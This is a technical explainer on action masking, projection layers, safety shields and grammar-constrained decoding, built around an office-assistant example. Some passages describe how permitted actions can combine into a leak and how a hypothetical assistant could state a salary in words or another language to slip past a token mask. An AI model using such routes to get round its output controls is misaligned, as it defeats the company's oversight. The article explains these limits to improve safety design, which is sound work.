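# Action masking, projection layers and safety shields: what they exclude and why permitted outputs can still combine into harm

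## What it means to exclude an output

Action masking, projection layers and safety shields restrict what a machine-learning system can output. Nobody writes a learned system's rules by hand, yet the people who run it often need certain outputs never to occur. A robot arm must not swing into a bystander, and a payment program must not spend money the account does not hold. Training can make such outputs rare, but masks, projections and shields aim to prevent them from taking effect at all. Each adds a component whose effect does not depend on what the system has learned. Engineers have tried them on drones, self-driving cars, power systems and robot arms.

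### States, actions and an office assistant

Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. At each step the system observes a state, a description of the current situation, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that measures how well the step served the goal. The policy is the learned rule that picks an action in each state. Today it is usually a neural network, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts to raise the total reward. A trace is the sequence of actions in one run of the system, together with the states if they are recorded.

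One example is an office assistant, a program that can read files, send messages and transfer money. Its state includes its current task, the files it can read and the account balance. Its reward might be the manager's rating of each finished task. In a short trace, it could read an invoice, transfer €300 to the supplier, then send the supplier a confirmation.

The company bars this assistant from the payroll folder. The assistant may send messages only to colleagues and listed clients, and may transfer money only to registered suppliers, up to €1,000 at a time and never more than the balance. A stated rule about what is forbidden is called a specification. In each state s, the specification determines the permitted set K(s), which contains the actions that a filter lets through. This set changes with the state. Once the balance falls to €200, a €300 transfer is no longer in K(s), even though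 the rules haven't changed.

The computation of K(s) can err. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a test that returns 1 for a state and action it can verify as safe, and 0 for everything else. The test may return 0 for a harmless action, which is a false alarm, but it must never return 1 for a dangerous one. A filter built on such a test can therefore be sound but frustrating to use, because it may block harmless actions.

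### Hard exclusion and penalties

Write g(s, θ) for the output that finally leaves the system in state s when the network has weights θ. A mechanism achieves hard exclusion if

g(s, θ) ∈ K(s) for every state s and every setting of the weights θ.

If the policy picks at random, the condition has to hold for every possible draw. "Every state" includes situations unlike anything in the training data. "Every setting of the weights" includes the random weights a network has before training, weights from halfway through training, weights that training has pushed in a bad direction, and weights edited by an intruder who leaves the filter alone.

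For example, *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for Entropy Prediction in Heterogeneous Systems* (2026) describes a network that predicts how fast a system generates entropy, a rate that can't be negative under the second law of thermodynamics. The network's last step takes a raw number h and returns ln(1 + e^h), which is about 5.007 for h = 5 and about 0.007 for h = −5. Since e^h is positive for any finite h, the logarithm is always of a number greater than 1 and is therefore positive. The network can't predict a negative rate, whatever weights it learns in training.

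The common alternative is a penalty, or soft constraint: the designer subtracts something from the reward whenever a forbidden action occurs, and training lowers that action's chances. How far can it lower them? A policy that chooses from a finite list usually ends in a function called softmax, which turns a score z for each action into a probability:

probability of action i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)).

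Softmax gives every option some positive probability, whatever the scores, because the exponential of a finite number is never zero. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) describes this as a limitation. Suppose the assistant has two options, and training has pushed the score of the forbidden transfer 10 points below the other. The transfer then has a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Over 100,000 such choices, we would expect it four or five times, and the chance that it happens at least once is about 99%. A larger gap lowers the transfer's probability, but the probability reaches zero only if the score goes to minus infinity, as *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax* (2018) points out.

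Hard exclusion requires every output the specification forbids to have zero probability under all weights. Replacing softmax with sparsemax, which *From Softmax to Sparsemax* proposes, does not guarantee this. Sparsemax gives some options a probability of exactly zero, but the learned scores determine which ones. If the weights change or an odd input arrives, a harmless action can get zero probability and a forbidden one can become possible again. Always taking the top-scoring action has the same problem. It prevents the system from picking a forbidden action through random sampling, but the choice still depends entirely on a learned ranking.

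Learned rankings can fail. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, note that penalties in training do not guarantee that a network will keep to its constraints, especially on inputs far from the training data. Krasowski and colleagues add that the penalty itself may be wrong, since a designer who writes a reward by hand can overlook a detail that the system then exploits. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, considered a learner that is punished for unsafe choices while a filter blocks them. They found no guarantee that the finished policy would avoid unsafe choices, and concluded that the filter has to stay on after training.

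Penalties are still useful because they need no model of the environment. The system learns about danger from experience, so Krasowski and colleagues recommend penalties where a mistake does little damage. Some methods fall between penalties and hard guarantees by bounding the probability of an unsafe action. A system can also combine approaches, such as a hard filter with a penalty each time the filter intervenes.

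Hard exclusion during training matters most when actions taken in training have real consequences. An assistant that learns on a live bank account, for example, makes its early mistakes with real money. If training happens in a simulator, a designer may prefer to add the filter only once training is finished, and the exclusion in use is just as strict. *Pinet* (2025), which describes a network with a built-in projection, compared training with the projection to adding it afterwards on a small optimisation benchmark. Constraint violations were the same, but the network trained with the projection produced solutions an order of magnitude better, because it could learn to allow for the correction.

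In the literature, "hard" does not always mean what the definition above requires. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a layer that provably satisfies a class of linear constraints on all inputs. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) also handles nonlinear constraints, but it uses repeated small corrections that, under certain regularity conditions, bring the output as close to the permitted set as one likes. A tiny overshoot in a robot's joint angle may be harmless, but a rule that payments go only to registered suppliers can't be approximately met, because a supplier is either registered or not.

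The definition also requires K(s) to contain at least one action, because no filter can return a permitted action in a state where every action is forbidden. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey in *Communications of the ACM*, the practical solution is to relax the requirements where possible. The office assistant avoids this problem because it can always wait, but a car at speed has no equivalent action.

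### Where a filter acts, and what happens to a blocked action

A filter can limit the options to a list of permitted actions before the policy chooses one. It can be the last layer of the network, which turns whatever the earlier layers produce into a permitted output. Or it can be a separate component that checks each action before execution.

Krasowski and colleagues identify three ways of altering an action. Masking removes the forbidden actions so that the policy chooses only among the rest. Projection swaps a forbidden action for the nearest permitted one. Replacement swaps it for a permitted action that need not resemble the original.

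In replacement, the policy proposes an action a. If a is in K(s), it goes through unchanged. If not, a fixed function of the state supplies a substitute from K(s). In the literature, this function usually either draws at random from the permitted set or calls a failsafe, such as a controller that brakes or a human who takes over. Drawing at random requires computing the whole permitted set, and if that takes too long, as it may when time is short or the situation is complicated, only the failsafe is left.

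A permitted substitute can still be a bad action. Suppose the office assistant proposes a transfer to an unknown account, and the shield replaces it with a random draw from K(s). The draw might be a €50 payment to a supplier who has billed nothing, which the specification allows. A failsafe that asks the manager is clearly better. To keep the substitute closer to the policy's own choice, Alshiekh and colleagues suggest letting the policy submit a ranked list of actions. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe action and goes outside the list only if everything on it is unsafe.

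Replacement complicates learning because the policy proposes one action and the environment responds to another. The designer can penalize the rejected proposal or credit it with the reward that the substitute earned. If the proposal gets that reward, the policy may never learn to avoid the forbidden action, which is tolerable only as long as the filter remains in place.

Krasowski and colleagues compared all three methods on two standard control problems, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small quadrotor. All three kept the system safe. Replacement, despite its crudeness, performed best on average across five learning algorithms, and adding a penalty for triggering the filter improved training further. These results suggest that a crude filter can be effective, but they are weak evidence about office software, where the distance between two actions is often hard to define.

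A filter applied after the policy chooses an action, but before the action takes effect, is also practical because it works with a policy that has already been trained and takes no account of the filter. Masking actions before the choice requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, though the survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that several popular algorithms have versions that do.

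### Filters with and without memory

The idea of a separate component that switches off forbidden steps is older than deep learning. Ramadge and Wonham (1987) formalised it for systems that move from event to event, such as factories, in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*. Schneider (2000) analysed execution monitors, which watch a program and stop it when it is about to break a rule, in *Enforceable Security Policies*. (In computer security, "policy" means the rules themselves, which reinforcement learning researchers call specifications.) Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) introduced the shield in *Shield Synthesis* to correct the outputs of hardware designs too complex to verify. Alshiekh and colleagues applied it to reinforcement learning two years later.

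The oldest of these designs already took past events into account. Ramadge and Wonham's later survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), defines a supervisor as a map from the whole string of events so far to the set of events that may come next. Their example is a cat and a mouse in a maze of one-way doors. The two must never meet, so which doors should be open depends on which of them has already moved.

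Many filters for neural networks are per-output filters, which test each output without any record of earlier ones. The constraints in *HardNet*, for instance, involve only the present input and output. This is enough for some rules. Bloem and colleagues use the example of traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The lights must never both be green, and both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches. A lookup table can enforce these rules. But both lights must also be red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. No table of single outputs can enforce that, because whether "green for the farm road" is acceptable depends on what the lights showed just before.

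A filter that looks only at the state can still have a memory if the designer includes past events in the state. For example, the office assistant's state might contain a log of everything it has read and sent. A filter has a memory if it receives a record of earlier outputs by any route.

Suppose it does not, and suppose the filter is otherwise perfect. Then every action in every trace lies in the permitted set for its step, for all weights and inputs. The assistant reads a client's confidential contract, which is in an open folder, and then sends a message to another client, whose address is on the list. The filter permits both actions. Schneider gives the example of a rule that no message may be sent after the program has read a file. That rule would have stopped the second action, but it depends on the order of actions, which K(s) does not include. The filter therefore excludes only traces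 that contain at least one forbidden action, and it prevents the harm the company was worried about only if that harm requires a forbidden action.

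## Masking forbidden actions and tokens

A mask changes the network's scores, called logits, just before softmax turns them into probabilities. Training never lowers a forbidden option's logit to minus infinity, so the mask sets it there.

### Masking a single choice

Suppose the office assistant can transfer money, ask the manager or wait, and its network gives these options the logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so the probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The account is nearly empty, so the transfer is not in K(s). The mask replaces the transfer's logit with minus infinity, whose exponential is 0. The remaining exponentials add up to 3.718, and the probabilities become 0, 0.731 and 0.269.

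Asking the manager is still 2.718 times as likely as waiting. For a single choice, masking gives exactly the probabilities we would get by sampling from the original policy many times and keeping only the permitted draws. This no longer holds when a system makes several choices in a row, which is a problem for language models.

The exclusion holds for any network weights because the mask overwrites the forbidden logit regardless of its value. But the mask needs a correct list of permitted actions. In a game the list follows from the rules, and in a physical system a shield may compute it from a model of the environment.

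Many programs use a large negative number instead of minus infinity. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives −10⁸ as an example. The exponential of that number is so small that a computer rounds it to zero, so the two versions normally behave alike. They differ if every action is forbidden. With minus infinity, softmax divides zero by zero and returns no usable probabilities. With −10⁸ everywhere, all the logits are equal, and softmax gives every forbidden action the same positive probability. The second failure is worse because the program keeps running and can choose a forbidden action without any sign of an error.

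### Training with a mask, and taking it away

Policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms, make an action more likely if good results followed it. They do this by adjusting the weights along a gradient, which gives the direction and size of each change. If the policy picked action i, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the logit zⱼ is

∂ log pᵢ / ∂zⱼ = (1 if i = j, otherwise 0) − pⱼ.

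Suppose the assistant asks the manager and this turns out well. Without a mask, the gradient for the three logits is (−0.665, 0.755, −0.090), which raises the logit for asking and lowers the other two. With the transfer masked, the gradient is (0, 0.269, −0.269), which pushes the transfer's logit neither up nor down.

Huang and Ontañón proved that training on this altered gradient is legitimate because it is the correct policy gradient of the masked policy. For each logit, the mask either passes the value through or returns a constant. Both functions are differentiable, so the masked policy is too.

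The zero also means the policy learns nothing about the forbidden action in that state. The action's logit may still drift, because the same weights affect several logits, but nothing in training makes it fall. This is harmless as long as the mask stays on.

Huang and Ontañón tested action masking in µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game, on a task where the policy had to send a worker to harvest resources and bring them back to base. At each step, the policy first selects a unit by its position on the map. Usually only two positions are valid, so a random pick succeeds one time in 8 on a 4×4 map but about one time in 288 on a 24×24 map. They trained some policies with a mask and others with a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action, with four random seeds per setting. They then ran the mask-trained policies without the mask.

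| Map | Return with the mask | Best return with any penalty | Return after removing the mask | Invalid unit choices per episode after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 33.53 | 63.57 |
| 10×10 | 40.00 | 0.50 | 25.93 | 128.76 |
| 16×16 | 40.00 | 1.00 | 17.32 | 165.12 |
| 24×24 | 40.00 | 0.50 | 17.37 | 150.06 |

Masking scaled well. The masked policies found their first reward within 0.08% of training on every map, and they reached the target return after 9% to 18% of it. Most of the penalised policies learned to avoid invalid units, but on the larger maps they hardly ever learned to harvest. The heaviest penalty produced returns of almost zero even on the smallest map.

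Huang and Ontañón were fairly optimistic about the results without the mask, since the policies still did useful work. For hard exclusion, the last column matters more. An episode lasts at most 200 steps, so on the 16×16 map the policy chose an invalid unit in the great majority of steps. It had learned to harvest without learning the rule against choosing invalid units. This agrees with Alshiekh and colleagues' finding that a filter has to stay on after training, though the evidence here comes from one simple task in one game.

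They also tried a partial version of masking, which samples from the masked probabilities but computes the gradient from the unmasked ones. It excludes the same actions, and its returns were about as good or better, but the policy changed much more from one update to the next. On the largest map, this version needed 49% of training to reach the target, compared with 18% for proper masking.

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) shows theoretically that, when a policy is trained without a mask, gradients from invalid actions spread through the network's shared features and exponentially suppress the same actions in unvisited states where they are valid. For example, an assistant that often attempts transfers from an empty account could become less likely to make transfers when the account has funds. With a mask, the logit for an invalid action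 receives no such gradient.

The mask in the µRTS experiments covered only two of the eight components of an action. These components include the unit, the type of action and a direction. On the largest map they allow about 3 billion combinations, so the network scores each component separately and needs only 1,188 logits. Huang and Ontañón masked the acting unit and the target of an attack, so the policy could still pick a direction that made no sense for the chosen action.

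Masking all eight separately would not fully solve this. Suppose the office assistant may pay established suppliers up to €1,000 but new ones only up to €100. Because the limit depends on the supplier, a supplier mask and an amount mask that are both fixed in advance must either allow a €900 payment to a new supplier or block one to an established supplier. If the assistant picks the supplier first, the program can compute the amount mask from that choice and enforce both limits.

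### Continuous actions

The thrust of a drone's motors can take any value in a range, so there is no list of logits to mask. The policy typically outputs a normal distribution and draws the action from it. The simplest form of masking rescales the whole action range to fit inside a permitted interval. In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) extended masking to other convex sets (sets that contain the straight line between any two of their points). This matters for a drone because how much thrust one motor may use can depend on the others.

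Their ray mask pulls every action towards the centre c of the permitted set. If the policy draws action a, the system executes

c + (d_K / d_A)(a − c),

where d_K is the distance from c to the edge of the permitted set in the direction of a, and d_A is the distance to the edge of the full action range. Take a range from −1 to 1 and a permitted set from 0 to 0.5, with its centre at 0.25. An action of 1 becomes 0.5. An action of 0.4, which was already permitted, becomes 0.3. Moving permitted actions may look wasteful, but it ensures that two different actions never end up at the same point. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues also proved that the policy gradient keeps its usual form, so a standard algorithm can train with the ray mask unchanged. The permitted set need not even be convex. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which also uses the ray mask,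 requires only that straight lines from the centre to the boundary stay inside the set.

With the generator mask, the policy chooses scaling factors instead of the action itself. The mask applies when the permitted actions form a zonotope, which is the set of points reached by adding fixed vectors to a centre, each vector scaled by a factor between −1 and 1. Any factors in that range yield a permitted action.

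The distributional mask is the method most similar to masked softmax. It sets the probability density to zero outside the permitted set and scales up the rest so that the total is 1. Sampling is difficult in several dimensions because there is usually no formula for drawing from the resulting distribution. The program instead takes a random walk through the permitted set, and the computation required grows with the cube of the number of dimensions.

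Stolz and colleagues compared the masks with unmasked training on four control tasks. In one, a point had to reach a goal behind an obstacle. The unmasked policy's average return was −71, while the ray, distributional and generator masks achieved about −20, −14 and 19. In another, a simulated walker had to stay within a power limit that more than 92% of its possible actions exceed. Unmasked training failed almost completely, partly because the episode ended whenever the walker broke the limit. With the limit removed, unmasked training did slightly better than the ray mask, but nearly all its actions would have broken the limit. The distributional mask was about 170 times slower than unmasked training on this task, so they left it out of the comparison.

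The 2024 version of the distributional mask drew actions from the truncated distribution but updated the policy as if they came from the original one, a shortcut much like the half-measure in µRTS. Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, found that this often ruins learning. In two- and three-dimensional obstacle tasks, two standard algorithms struggled or failed with the original probabilities but learned with better estimates of the truncated ones. On a drone task, however, one algorithm did slightly better with the shortcut for one type of permitted set.

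Stolz and colleagues give two reasons for the failures. The shortcut leaves out how the permitted share of the probability changes with the weights, so the gradient may point in the wrong direction. The updates can also be tiny if the original distribution lies mostly outside the permitted set, because every executed action then comes from its tail. Their sampler is also faster because it tries ordinary draws first and starts a random walk only if, say, 100 draws in a row land outside a convex permitted set.

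Some methods called "masking" restrict actions only loosely. In *CAMEL* (2025), a language model suggests a range of sensible actions, but the learner is held to that range only some of the time during training, so no action is excluded. This is reasonable when the range is only a guess.

### Masking the words of a language model

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a chunk of characters such as a word or part of a word. At each step, the model assigns a logit to every token in its vocabulary. Masking works as before, except that the state is now the text so far. Researchers call this constrained decoding. It is useful when another program has to read the output, because one missing bracket can make a command unreadable.

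The mask must block every token that would make valid text impossible. For simple formats, a finite automaton can identify these tokens. An automaton is a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads characters. If the assistant must write an amount of one to three digits followed by "EUR", the automaton has a state for each number of digits so far and further states for the letters. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) defines the valid tokens in a state as those that lead to a live state, one from which the text can still be completed correctly.

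Tokens complicate masking because they rarely match the units of the format. If the format allows three digits, the token "00" is valid after one digit but not after two. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, solved this by indexing the vocabulary in advance. The program looks up the permitted tokens for each state of the automaton instead of testing the whole vocabulary at every step. *SGLang* (2023) used the same kind of automaton to enforce common data formats.

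Automata can't handle unlimited nesting, such as brackets inside brackets, because they would need a separate state for every depth. A context-free grammar can describe such formats with rules that refer to themselves. The program runs an incremental parser, which tracks the structure of the unfinished text and returns the tokens that may come next. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) showed that this works with any model that generates text from left to right and any method of choosing tokens. The method needs access to the model's token probabilities, which commercial services such as OpenAI's did not provide at the time.

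Much of the later work concerns speed. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) analyses the vocabulary and the grammar together, so the program can skip combinations no token could produce. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) lists several engines, including XGrammar and llguidance, that have substantially reduced the overhead for grammars known in advance. The paper addresses a harder case, in which new rules arrive while the model is partway through generating text.

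*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that if generation ends, the finished text conforms to the grammar. This holds because every step leaves text that can still be completed, and the model can stop only where the text is complete. But generation may not end by itself, and if a length limit cuts it off, the result may be half a command. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states that its guarantee covers neither termination nor whether a generated program does the right thing.

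The tokens that a token mask permits depend on all the earlier ones, so it can enforce rules about a whole string, such as a lower payment limit for new suppliers. But it normally tracks only the string in progress, so a grammar for payment commands can't add up the payments the assistant made that morning.

### How token masks distort the choice among valid texts

A mask that checks only whether a valid ending exists ignores how likely that ending is. For example, the office assistant might be allowed to write only "Pay 300 EUR" or "Hold 300 EUR". Its model gives the first token "Pay" a probability of 0.9 and "Hold" 0.1. But the model usually continues "Pay" with "ment needs the manager's approval", which the grammar does not allow. The permitted ending " 300 EUR", treated here as one token for simplicity, has a probability of only 0.01 after "Pay" and 0.9 after "Hold".

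Both first tokens can lead to a valid command, so the mask allows both. The assistant starts with "Pay" in 90% of runs. In those runs, the mask then removes every ending except " 300 EUR", so the assistant issues the payment.

The model's own probabilities for the two commands are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for "Pay 300 EUR" and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for "Hold 300 EUR". If we let the model write freely and kept only the valid commands, "Pay" would make up 0.009 / 0.099, or about 9%. The mask has made the payment roughly ten times as likely as it should be. The mask's guarantee still holds, because both commands are permitted, but the assistant now usually pays when the unmasked model would usually have asked for approval.

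Park, Wang and colleagues demonstrated the effect on Mixtral-8x7B in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024). They asked the model for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, which it produces about 90% of the time without a mask. When they added a grammar that accepts only 00000 and any five-digit binary string that starts with 1, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. About half of the time the model began with 0, and the mask then allowed only 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works through the same grammar for a model that assigns all 17 valid strings equal probability. Token masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, when it should be 1/17.

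The correct probabilities preserve the model's relative odds between any two valid texts, which is the goal of *AdapTrack* (2025). In theory, a decoder could produce them by multiplying each token's probability, at every step, by the chance that the model would finish with a valid text if it continued freely after that token. Park and colleagues call this chance the expected future grammaticality. It is 0.01 for "Pay" and 0.9 for "Hold", but ordinary masking in effect treats both as 1. Computing it exactly is generally impractical because it requires adding up the probabilities of all possible endings, and each probability depends on the whole network.

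*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) describes the same error in terms of the share of probability that the valid tokens hold. At each step, masking divides each valid token's probability by that share. The share is 0.01 after "Pay", so the payment's probability grows a hundredfold, from 0.009 to 0.9. The distortion builds up over a text if the share is repeatedly small. The paper's remedy is to condition the constrained output on a draft.

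Park and colleagues proposed adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures, or ASAp, which learns from its earlier samples. It starts as ordinary masking. After each sample, it records how much probability the mask removed at each step and lowers its estimates accordingly. In the payment example, one sample that starts with "Pay" reveals the 0.01. The weights for the next sample are then 0.009 for "Pay" and 0.1 for "Hold", so the probability of "Pay" falls from 90% to about 8%. After a sample that starts with "Hold", the probabilities are exact.

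Real texts have far more possible continuations. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 tasks with the model Mistral-7B. ASAp came closer than masking to the correct distribution on two kinds of programming problem, but ended up slightly further from it on a few sentence-parsing tasks. On some tasks it had barely improved after all 2,000 samples. A better distribution also did not always give better answers. ASAp produced correct programs 38% more often than masking on one kind of programming problem and 73% less often on the other.

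*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp is slow because it has to encounter each kind of error before it can allow for it, and the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with the length of the text. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) instead uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that approach a target distribution through a series of random changes. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask and trains the model under it, with rewards for whole texts, so that the model can adapt to the restriction. This may be more practical for a company that uses one format all the time, but it aims for high rewards rather than for matching the original model's probabilities.

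These corrections change how often each permitted text appears, but not which texts are possible. They can therefore make a bad permitted command rarer, but they can't rule it out.

### Form and meaning

A token mask excludes strings of a certain form. Suppose the company wants to keep salaries out of messages and masks every amount in digits. The assistant can still write "four thousand two hundred", give the figure in French, or say that one employee earns twice as much as another whose salary everyone knows. The company could mask number words too, but that would prevent only one of these and would also block a harmless message about a meeting for twelve people.

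*Decode-Time Grammars* gives a measure, in bits, of how much freedom a mask leaves. A fixed string leaves 0 bits, while unrestricted text leaves almost log₂ of the vocabulary size per token. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that is about 17 bits per token, or 340 bits for a 20-token message. A salary of up to a million euros fits into 20 bits, so even a mask that removed most possible messages could leave many ways to state it.

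The gap also matters when nobody is trying to get around the rule. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on language models that translate plain instructions into formal languages. The translations usually had valid syntax, but on one benchmark for a language that describes planning problems, only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning. A grammar mask could fix the remaining syntax errors without correcting the meaning. The exact percentages deserve caution because Dantas and colleagues give most of their main findings the lowest grade of certainty.

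A mask could target meaning by using a classifier trained to recognise salary information, which would catch more phrasings than a list of forbidden strings. But the classifier is also a learned system and can make mistakes, so the mask could not guarantee that the company's rule is followed.

Masks work best where each meaning can be written in only one way. If a payment program accepts only account names from a fixed list, and the mask permits only those names, the assistant can't name any other account. The program reads the field literally, so synonyms and paraphrases don't work. But the same command may also have a free-text field for a note to the supplier, where the assistant can write anything that can be spelled with the ordinary characters the grammar allows.

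## Projecting outputs onto a permitted set

A system that outputs numbers, such as motor forces or amounts of money, can use a projection instead of a mask. The network can produce any numbers, and the projection moves forbidden ones to the nearest permitted point.

Suppose the office assistant divides money between two suppliers, Adler and Brandt, who may receive at most €1,000 in total. The network outputs €800 for Adler and €600 for Brandt, which is €400 too much. The projection takes €200 off each payment, so the company pays Adler €600 and Brandt €400.

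### The nearest permitted point

Write y for the network's raw output and K for the permitted set in the current state. The projection is

P(y) = the point z in K for which ‖z − y‖ is smallest,

where ‖z − y‖ is the straight-line distance between z and y. If y is already permitted, its distance from itself is zero, so it stays where it is. If K is convex and includes its own boundary, there is exactly one nearest point. Otherwise there can be a tie. If payments had to be either at most €100 or at least €500, then €300 would be equally close to both. Krasowski and colleagues allow other measures of distance too.

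The projection has a simple formula for a single linear rule a·z ≤ b, where a·z means a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … with fixed numbers a₁, a₂ and so on. For the two suppliers, a = (1, 1) and b = 1,000.

If y breaks the rule, the nearest permitted point must lie on the boundary, where a·z = b, because from anywhere further inside we could still move closer to y. To find it, we minimise

½‖z − y‖² + λ(a·z − b),

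where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, an extra unknown that enforces the condition a·z = b. Setting the derivative with respect to z to zero gives z = y − λa, so the correction runs at right angles to the boundary. Putting this into a·z = b gives λ = (a·y − b) / ‖a‖². If y obeys the rule, no correction is necessary and λ is zero. One formula covers both cases:

P(y) = y − a · max(0, a·y − b) / ‖a‖².

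For the payments, a·y = 1,400 and ‖a‖² = 2, so λ = 200, and the formula subtracts 200 from each.

The rule may also depend on the network's input. Min and Azizan give the example of a network with one input x and two outputs, where the first output must be at least x times the second. In the notation above, a = (−1, x) and b = 0. For x = 1, the first output must be at least the second, and the raw output (3, 5) breaks this rule by 2. Since ‖a‖² = 2, λ is 1, and the result is (3, 5) − (−1, 1) = (4, 4). For x = 2, the same raw output becomes (4.4, 2.2). The calculation works for any y, so the result is permitted whatever the network's weights are.

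### Rules about what happens next

The payment limit applies directly to the output. In robotics, the rule is usually about the result of an action, such as where a drone will be a moment later, so the designer first has to turn it into a rule about the action itself.

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal et al., 2018) does this with a learned model. Its safety layer predicts the change in each safety-relevant quantity as a linear function of the action. Suppose a spaceship is at position 0.9 in a corridor with a wall at 1.0. The model predicts that each unit of thrust will move the ship by 0.2, and the policy proposes a thrust of 1, which would take the ship to 1.1. The rule 0.9 + 0.2 × thrust ≤ 1.0 is linear, so the formula applies. It gives λ = 0.1 / 0.04 = 2.5 and reduces the thrust to 1 − 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If there are several such rules, the safety layer computes λ for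 each and corrects only for the rule with the largest λ, assuming that no more than one rule matters at a time.

Dalal and colleagues made videos in which the spaceship turned redder as λ grew. It turned red less often as training went on, because the policy learned to avoid the walls without help.

The projection can fail if its model of the system is wrong. If a unit of thrust actually moves the ship by 0.3, the corrected action takes it to 1.05, past the wall. Krasowski and colleagues classify the safety layer as a method that offers probabilistic rather than hard guarantees. A hard guarantee requires a model that covers everything the real system might do, including disturbances.

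With such a model, a designer can use a control barrier function, which is a function h of the state that is positive or zero only in safe states. The action may not make h fall faster than α times its current value, for some fixed α > 0. For example, let h be a drone's distance from a wall in metres, and let the drone choose the speed at which it approaches. With α = 0.5 per second, it may approach the wall at up to 1 metre per second from 2 metres away, but at only 10 centimetres per second from 20 centimetres away, and the limit reaches zero at the wall. At each moment this is a linear limit on the action, so the projection is easy to compute. Finding a suitable h can be much harder, especially if the obstacles move.

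The choice of h also depends on what the system controls. Min and Azizan tested their method on a simulated vehicle that had to avoid two elliptical obstacles by choosing its accelerations. An acceleration changes the vehicle's speed at once but its distance from an obstacle only later. If h is just the distance, the action does not appear in the rule, so there is nothing to project. They therefore used an h that also includes how fast the distance is changing.

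### Several rules at once

Suppose Adler has an overdue invoice and must receive at least €700, while the €1,000 limit on the total still applies. If we correct for one rule at a time, applying the limit to (800, 600) gives (600, 400). Raising Adler's payment to €700 then gives (700, 400), which is €100 over the limit. Another round leaves an excess of €50, and the next leaves €25. The payments approach (700, 300), the permitted point nearest to (800, 600), but never reach it.

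Min and Azizan found a formula that satisfies several such rules in one step. They write the rules as lower ≤ Ay ≤ upper, where A is a matrix with one row for each quantity that has a limit. Here the rows are (1, 1) for the total and (1, 0) for Adler's payment. The formula is

P(y) = y + A⁺(shortfall − excess),

where the shortfall is max(0, lower − Ay), the excess is max(0, Ay − upper), and A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ is the pseudoinverse of A. To see why this works, multiply both sides by A. Since AA⁺ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, AP(y) = Ay + shortfall − excess. Any quantity that was too low ends up exactly at its lower limit, any quantity that was too high ends up at its upper limit, and the others stay the same.

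In the example, the total is €400 too high and Adler's €800 is acceptable, so the formula cuts the total to €1,000 without changing Adler's payment, which gives (800, 200). This is permitted but isn't the nearest permitted point. It is €400 away from the raw output, while (700, 300) is about €316 away. Brandt bears the whole cut, which matters when using the formula in a payment program.

The formula requires that all the rules can hold together for every input and that A has full row rank, meaning no row is a linear combination of the others. A can therefore have at most as many rows as there are outputs. Each row can have both a lower and an upper limit, so n outputs allow up to 2n inequalities.

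Some ordinary rules fail this condition. If the raw output is (1,200, 600), the formula keeps Adler's €1,200 and brings the total down to €1,000, so Brandt's payment becomes minus €200. Forbidding negative payments to Brandt would require a third row, but two outputs allow only two. In general, n payments that can't be negative and have a capped total need n + 1 rows. The condition applies to each input separately, so rules for different inputs don't count together toward the limit. Min and Azizan combined four different limits on a function, each for its own range of inputs, into a single row whose numbers change with the input.

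For other convex sets, the program can search for the nearest point numerically. The solver in *Pinet* splits this problem into two easy ones. For the two suppliers, it would treat the total as an extra variable, so that the rules consist of one equation defining the total and limits on single variables. A short formula projects onto the equation, and projecting onto the limits replaces any number beyond its limit with the limit itself. The solver alternates between these steps while continually pulling the result back towards y. The same approach handles balls, some cones and shares that must add up to 1.

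Training also requires the solver's derivatives, which describe how the final output changes if y changes slightly. A program could compute them by storing every iteration and working backwards, but this can take a lot of memory. *Pinet* instead uses the fact that the solver settles at a point that one more iteration would leave unchanged. Differentiating this condition gives a system of linear equations for the derivatives, so the program needs only the final result.

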